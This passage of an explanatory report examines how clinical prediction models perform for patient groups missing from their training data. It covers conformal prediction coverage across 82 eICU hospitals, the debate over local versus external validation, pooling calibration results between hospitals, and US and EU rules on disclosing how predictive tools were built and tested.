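The Maasstad model's training data included no heart surgery patients. Its average prediction for these patients at OLVG was still fairly close to the observed rate, but it ranked them by risk less well than the local model did. The OLVG model was trained on thousands of heart surgery patients and ranked those at Amsterdam UMC nearly as well as the local model did, but it overestimated their risk almost fourfold. In these cases, whether the training data included such patients was a reasonable guide to how well a model ranked them, but a poor guide to its calibration.

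These examples are imperfect because the OLVG model predicted an average risk of only 4.7% for OLVG's own heart surgery patients, so the Amsterdam UMC records must have differed in some ways that raised the predicted risk. A detector might have flagged some of those records because of these differences.

Dam and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy for patients with different autoencoder scores at Amsterdam UMC. The AUROC of the imported models stayed fairly stable as records became more unusual, but all the models did worse for patients with scores above the 99th percentile. A hospital that withheld predictions for the most unusual tenth of its patients would therefore have lost many predictions that were about as good as the rest.

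### Prediction sets with a promised error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes, and promises that the set will contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. It needs a model and a separate sample of calibration patients whose outcomes are known:

1. Give each calibration patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted 30% risk of death scores 0.70 if they died and 0.30 if they survived.
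2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. With n patients, the threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, it is the 90th.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would give, and include every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60. A patient with a predicted 20% risk of death gets the set "survives", because survival scores 0.20 and death scores 0.80. A patient with a 70% risk gets "dies". At 50%, both outcomes score 0.50, so the set contains both and gives staff no guidance. With a threshold below 0.50, some patients would get an empty set.

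The guarantee follows from ranking the patients' scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even for a bad model, though its prediction sets will be less informative.

The argument fails when the new patients come from a different population. If the model is less accurate for children, their scores will tend to be higher. If 25% of children score above 0.60, the sets will be wrong for that 25% instead of the intended 10%, and no one could tell from the sets alone.

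### Coverage across 82 hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coverage, the share of patients whose prediction set contains the true outcome, falls in practice. The study used first-day data to predict death in hospital for 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals, with different hospitals for training, calibration and testing. A similar test between six care units in MIMIC-IV included 58,879 patients. The target coverage was 90%.

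They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a measurement such as urine output. They then checked coverage in many more groups, each defined by whether patients had or lacked one of dozens of measurements. The table gives averages over repeated divisions of the hospitals or units.

| Test and model | All patients | Worst group | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 hospitals, logistic regression | 89.7% | 78.8% | 88.5% |
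| 82 hospitals, boosted trees | 89.5% | 78.4% | 16.1% |
| 82 hospitals, neural network | 89.8% | 82.1% | 44.8% |
| Six care units, logistic regression | 88.5% | 78.6% | 90.4% |
| Six care units, boosted trees | 91.0% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| Six care units, neural network | 90.5% | 82.8% | 55.0% |

Overall coverage stayed close to the target, but the error rate in the worst group was up to twice the intended 10%. Picking the worst of many groups exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, but chance is unlikely to explain most of it in eICU, where even the smallest group had 775 patients. The groups were defined by what staff measured, so these figures don't show coverage by age, sex or race.

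The results were worse for patients who died. With boosted trees, only 16.1% of these patients in eICU had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method can come close to 90% coverage by almost always predicting survival. When You and colleagues set separate thresholds for each combination of outcome and risk level, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%. But 63.7% of patients then had a set containing both death and survival, so the method made no useful prediction for them.

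Compared with a single threshold, separate thresholds for patients with and without the chosen measurement brought coverage in those two groups an average of 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points closer to 90%. Within individual eICU hospitals, the gains were smaller or disappeared. One reason is that opposite errors cancel when hospitals are combined. If a group's coverage is 80% at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, its combined coverage is 90%, even though coverage is 10 points off at each hospital.

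If a group has no calibration patients, it cannot have its own threshold, and the procedure used by You and colleagues returns both outcomes for every member. This satisfies the guarantee because one of the two outcomes must be correct, but it doesn't help doctors predict which.

### Choosing among existing models

A hospital choosing between published models might prefer the one whose original patients most resemble its own. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tests a simple measure of resemblance on patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The measure is the difference between two cohorts in five-year recurrence-free survival, the proportion of patients alive without a recurrence after five years.

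For example, this proportion was 21.6% among patients at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore who had surgery alone, 24.4% in Yokohama, 24.6% in Rotterdam and 61.6% in Graz. When the researchers applied models trained at Johns Hopkins elsewhere, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was below 10 percentage points in Yokohama and Rotterdam, where the proportion was similar, but almost 35 points in Graz.

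The rank correlation between this difference and the calibration error was 0.80 across all pairs of surgery-only cohorts and 0.74 for patients who also had chemotherapy. In every surgery-only cohort, the model from the most similar cohort had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error of the four imported models. Each treatment type had only five cohorts, and each cohort appears in several pairs, so the 20 pairs provide less evidence than 20 independent pairs would.

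Some of this correlation follows almost automatically from how calibration error is calculated. If a model gave every patient the average risk of its original cohort, its calibration error would exactly equal the difference in outcome rates. The high correlation therefore suggests that the recorded predictors, such as the number and size of the tumours, explained little of the difference in outcomes between hospitals.

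Good calibration also didn't guarantee a useful model. The model from Graz was fairly well calibrated in Cleveland, where most patients were also at low risk, but its predicted risks ranged only from about 20% to 45%. Using it to decide who should get chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

The measure requires a five-year outcome rate for the new patients, which a published figure or a registry might supply. With that rate and the patients' predictor values, a hospital could also recalibrate the model's average prediction. For a group missing from every published model, choosing between models may not help much. Children and low-risk adults might have the same death rate for different reasons, and a comparison of rates would treat them as similar.

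### Showing the comparable patients

*Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that a model should return a group of comparable past patients and their outcomes instead of only a risk score. Doctors could see how many such patients there were and remove any who did not belong. The paper offers hypotheses for others to test, but no evidence yet that this approach makes predictions safer.

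Reporting the number of comparable patients alongside a risk score would show how precise the estimate is. If 3 of 12 comparable patients died, the estimated risk is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 53%. If 300 of 1,200 died, the estimate is the same but the interval is about 23% to 28%. A doctor could reasonably give the first estimate much less weight.

Deciding which patients count as comparable is difficult. Zheng points out that the best comparison group for predicting kidney injury in a 75-year-old on diuretics may not be the best one for predicting heart failure in the same person. A large group can also be falsely reassuring. A search that matched patients on blood pressure and laboratory results but not age might find 1,200 adults for a teenager, but their outcomes could be a poor guide to the teenager's risk.

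### Who bears the cost of withheld predictions

If a hospital withholds predictions for unusual records, the patients affected will often come from groups that were missing from the training data. Suppose a hospital treats 950 adults and 50 children, and its software flags 10% of the adults' records and 60% of the children's as unusual. The hospital withholds 125 predictions, or 12.5% of the total, but it withholds them from children six times as often as from adults.

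Withholding predictions can also make a model look better without improving anyone's care. If the Brier score is 0.030 for 90% of patients and 0.080 for the other 10%, the overall score is 0.035. Withholding predictions for the second group improves the reported score to 0.030, but those patients get no prediction. A hospital should therefore report how many predictions it withholds in each group alongside the model's accuracy.

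Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend adapting the model when a substantial share of patients is unlike the training data, which was the case at three of their five hospitals. At the other two, they consider it enough to flag such patients. This is sensible for a hospital as a whole, but a small share of all patients can still include nearly everyone in a small group.

Whether withholding a prediction leaves patients worse off depends on what doctors would do without it. The model that Dam and colleagues tested helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care. A risk estimate four times too high could keep someone there unnecessarily, so giving no prediction may be better. With a sepsis alert, staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is at low risk. A system that withholds predictions therefore needs to make clear that it has not assessed the patient.

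An imperfect prediction may also be better than none. A model that catches 80% of deteriorating adults but only 60% of deteriorating children could still help the children if doctors would otherwise notice only half of them in time. The studies of detectors and prediction sets described here used past records, so they could not measure what happens to patients when doctors receive no prediction.

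A hospital can run the model for these patients without showing staff the results. Once enough outcomes are known, it can check the predictions against them and recalibrate the model if necessary. Otherwise, the group could go without predictions indefinitely.

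## Whether any model can be called validated for everyone

A hospital that runs a model silently and checks the predictions against its own patients' outcomes is carrying out local validation. Researchers disagree about whether such tests should supplement external validation or replace it, and about whether it makes sense to call a model "validated" when its accuracy varies so much between hospitals and patient groups.

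### Three positions

In their *BMJ* series, Collins and colleagues and Riley and colleagues recommend testing a model on data that represent the patients and setting it will serve. The test data should have matching inclusion criteria, measurements taken as staff would take them in practice, and follow-up long enough to observe the outcome. Collins and colleagues criticise much current external validation. Researchers often use whatever dataset is convenient, and they probably publish favourable results more readily than poor ones. Some journals refuse papers on new models that lack an external test, which may encourage small, unrepresentative tests. If the original data were large and already represented the intended patients, Collins and colleagues think an immediate external test may be unnecessary.

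Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a model "validated". A single external test covers only one place and period, and common pass marks, such as an AUROC above 0.7, have no scientific basis. Even good results from dozens of varied locations would not guarantee good results at the next one. They still want more external tests, followed by a local test before a hospital uses the model.

These two positions are closer than they sound. Van Calster is a co-author of the paper by Collins and colleagues, who also accept that nobody can prove a model is always valid. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) suggest wording that fits both positions. They say a model can be "valid for" a particular population and setting, but never simply valid. Their example is T-MACS, a model built in Manchester to identify heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. A careful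 internal validation may be enough if only the hospital that supplied the data will use the model. A London hospital would need a new test, because the existing test from Australia and New Zealand would be of little use to it.

The third position is that researchers should not aim for one model that works at every hospital. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a model that predicts a contagious infection well at hospital A and badly at hospital B, because only hospital A has a policy that restricts antibiotics. They see no reason for hospital A to stop using it. They argue that insisting that a model work everywhere often produces one that is mediocre at many sites. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, go further, proposing that every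 hospital test a model before using it and regularly afterwards.

Others, including Marconi and Cabitza (2025), still defend external validation as essential. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the term. *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023) points to an earlier guideline that recommended external validation "whenever possible" without making clear what kind of generalisability it meant.

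### The argument for local validation

The case for replacing external validation with local tests rests on four premises:

1. Good results elsewhere do not show that a model will work at a particular hospital.
2. Tests on the hospital's own patients do show this.
3. The model's performance there will change over time.
4. The hospital can collect enough outcomes to measure performance, and to keep measuring it.

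Youssef and colleagues argue for the first three. They mostly assume the fourth, since they expect access to past records to become normal.

The first premise holds more for some models than for others. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts death from covid-19 and was tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new cohort could be from 77% below the model's prediction to 89% above it. Collins and colleagues describe another covid-19 model, which predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen. Its developers left out one British region at a time, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77.

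The two models predict different outcomes, and regions of one country differ less than 16 countries do. But the contrast shows that a hospital can learn from external tests at several sites how much a model's performance is likely to vary. If performance has varied little across many similar hospitals, good results there are reasonable evidence that the model will also work at this one, at least for ranking patients.

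A model's performance is likely to vary more when its predictors or outcome depend on how a hospital works. Youssef and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, where patients, care and record-keeping differ widely. Futoma and colleagues point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts these deaths therefore partly predicts that decision, which depends on patients' wishes and local practice as well as illness.

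### Patients who have not yet arrived

A local test uses the hospital's own laboratories, staff and recording habits, but it covers only the kinds of patients the hospital has already treated. If a general hospital opens a children's ward, its records of adults cannot show how well the model will work for children.

In a longer version of their paper, *All models are local* (2023), Youssef and colleagues recommend that hospitals with no suitable data run a silent pilot phase and then adjust the model. They prefer this to borrowing a model that has done well in a similar population, because there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and hospitals with similar patients can still have very different equipment and routines.

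Their example is a general model of deterioration that researchers adapted to covid-19 patients with small amounts of data from the first weeks of the pandemic. These patients were a truly absent group, because no model built before the pandemic could have included them. But the case is unusually favourable, since they arrived in large numbers and many of them soon deteriorated. For a small group, such as the 30 children a year in the earlier example, a pilot would take many years.

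No local evidence can exist for a new group's first patients, so during the pilot staff must either do without predictions for that group or rely on evidence from elsewhere. A test at a children's hospital would be imperfect evidence for a general hospital, but much better than none. The second premise therefore doesn't support abandoning external validation for groups missing from the training data.

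### Change over time and the shortage of outcomes

The third premise is well supported. Besides EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, Van Calster and colleagues cite kidney injury models built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on later admissions up to 2012. The AUROC again held steady, at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Policies can also change suddenly. If hospital A dropped its antibiotic policy, its infection model would need updating.

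The fourth premise is the weakest. Van Calster and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an external test needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, and the same minimum applies to a local test. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* reports simulated tests of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. The calibration curves varied widely between tests, even though the model's probabilities were correct by design. *External validation of predictive models for prolonged postoperative ileus following colorectal resection*, a single-hospital study of slow bowel recovery after surgery, also had 43 events, and its estimates were imprecise.

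Repeating the validation makes the shortage of patients worse, because each round can use only recent ones. If a model predicts 25 deaths in a year at a small hospital and 20 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.24, so the hospital can't tell whether the model overestimates risk. A hospital five times as large, with 100 deaths against 125 predicted, would have an interval of about 0.66 to 0.97 and could be fairly confident that the predictions were too high. The small hospital could combine five years of data, but the model's performance might change during that time.

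Even large hospitals can record too few deaths in small groups to validate a model for them quickly. If 100 patients die each year and a group accounts for 5% of the deaths, the hospital will need 20 years to observe 100 deaths in that group. Local validation can therefore show that a model works for a hospital's patients as a whole but leave its accuracy for most minorities unknown.

### Sharing results between hospitals

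Hospitals could address this shortage by sharing their test results. Fifty hospitals of that size would observe about 250 deaths a year in the same group. They could check calibration without exchanging patient records if each reported how many patients were in the group, how many deaths the model predicted and how many occurred. Very small counts might identify individuals, so some hospitals would have to combine several years of data. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy*, a systematic review, similarly notes that small datasets may be insufficient for building a model but still useful for showing how an existing one performs.

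A hospital can then combine its own result with the shared one. A standard way to do this is

log(combined ratio) = w × log(local ratio) + (1 − w) × log(shared ratio)

where each ratio is observed deaths divided by predicted deaths. The weight w is τ² / (τ² + 1/d), where d is the number of local deaths and τ is the standard deviation of the true log ratios between hospitals. If the shared ratio for a group is 1.3 and a hospital has 5 deaths where the model predicted 2.5, the local ratio is 2.0. With τ at 0.2, w is 0.17 and the combined ratio is 1.4, close to the shared result. If the hospital had 100 deaths and 50 predicted, w would be 0.8 and the combined ratio 1.8. This makes use of local evidence without relying heavily on five deaths.

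Sharing results works best when hospitals test the same model. If each hospital retrains it on its own patients, as with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, 50 hospitals produce results for 50 different models. Hospitals could reduce this problem by running the original model silently alongside the local version and reporting results for both. Sperrin and colleagues also warn that a large family of tailored models would be hard to track and maintain.

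When a hospital has too little data to test a model itself, Sperrin and colleagues suggest describing the "validation gap", the differences between its patients and those in existing tests. They also suggest reweighting results from elsewhere. This can help with a group that is rare locally but common at other hospitals, but not with a group on which no hospital has tested the model.

Although Futoma and colleagues criticise the idea of a universal model, they accept that testing whether a model transfers to a new institution requires data from several centres. They also suggest that hospitals share methods for preparing data and for building and monitoring models, which may transfer better than the models themselves.

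### Standards for research

The main research standards are voluntary, and each covers a different step. Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 update of a reporting checklist for prediction studies, describe how representative their data are, compare the patients used for testing with those used for training, and report performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. The checklist covers only what researchers report, so a paper can meet it and still describe a model that works badly for women.

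PROBAST helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy and relevant. Reviewers check, among other things, whether researchers had good reasons for excluding patients and whether they defined and assessed predictors in a similar way for everyone. Riley and colleagues also recommend using PROBAST's questions to choose test data. Reviewers then judge whether the study's patients and setting match the ones they are interested in. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, extends the tool to machine learning and has reviewers assess a model's development separately from its testing.

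The STANDING Together recommendations, from December 2024, start earlier, calling for the people who compile health data to document which groups the data include and which may be missing. This documentation is the most direct response to absent groups, since a developer who downloads a public database may not otherwise know whom its compilers excluded. The recommendations also call for developers to check performance in groups that might be at a disadvantage.

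All these standards depend on developers stating whom the model is for. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites a review in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the intended population. In the studies that reported the type of hospital, all the centres were specialist or academic. One of the studies applied a model from such centres in ordinary hospitals, where patients were older but the outcome was less common. The model severely overestimated these patients' risk.

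### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The training and test data for such systems must be "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose, including for the groups who will use them or be subject to them. Developers must also take account of the geographical setting and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for particular groups. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

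The phrase "intended purpose" limits how much this can help groups missing from the training data. If a company states that its model is only for adults, it need not include children in its data. That is reasonable when hospitals use the model only for adults, but it gives companies little reason to collect data on groups that are expensive to study.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The draft, which would not be binding even if finalized, recommends testing devices on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results for subgroups. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

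Models that hospitals build for their own use fit poorly into device rules designed for commercial products. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that Congress should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

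Since January 2025, American rules have required certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the intended patients, the training data, known limits, how developers tested the tool, and how well it performed. The HTI-5 rule, finalised on October 26, 2026, removes this requirement and a duty to manage the tools' risks.

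The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, issued the rule. Most of the changes take effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on January 1, 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). ONC argues that the rule as a whole will reduce the burden on developers, leave them more time for what hospitals need and give hospitals more choice of software. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected savings at $1.55 billion. The final rule is narrower than the overhaul ONC proposed in December 2025 (Landi, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, 2026), but it still removes the disclosure requirement for predictive tools.

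The change makes local validation more necessary and harder. A hospital can measure a model's overall accuracy without knowing how its developers trained it. But a hospital that treats only a few children may never learn from its own test that the training data included no children, and the software company will no longer have to disclose this to keep its certification. Hospitals can still ask for this information before they sign a contract, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on it.
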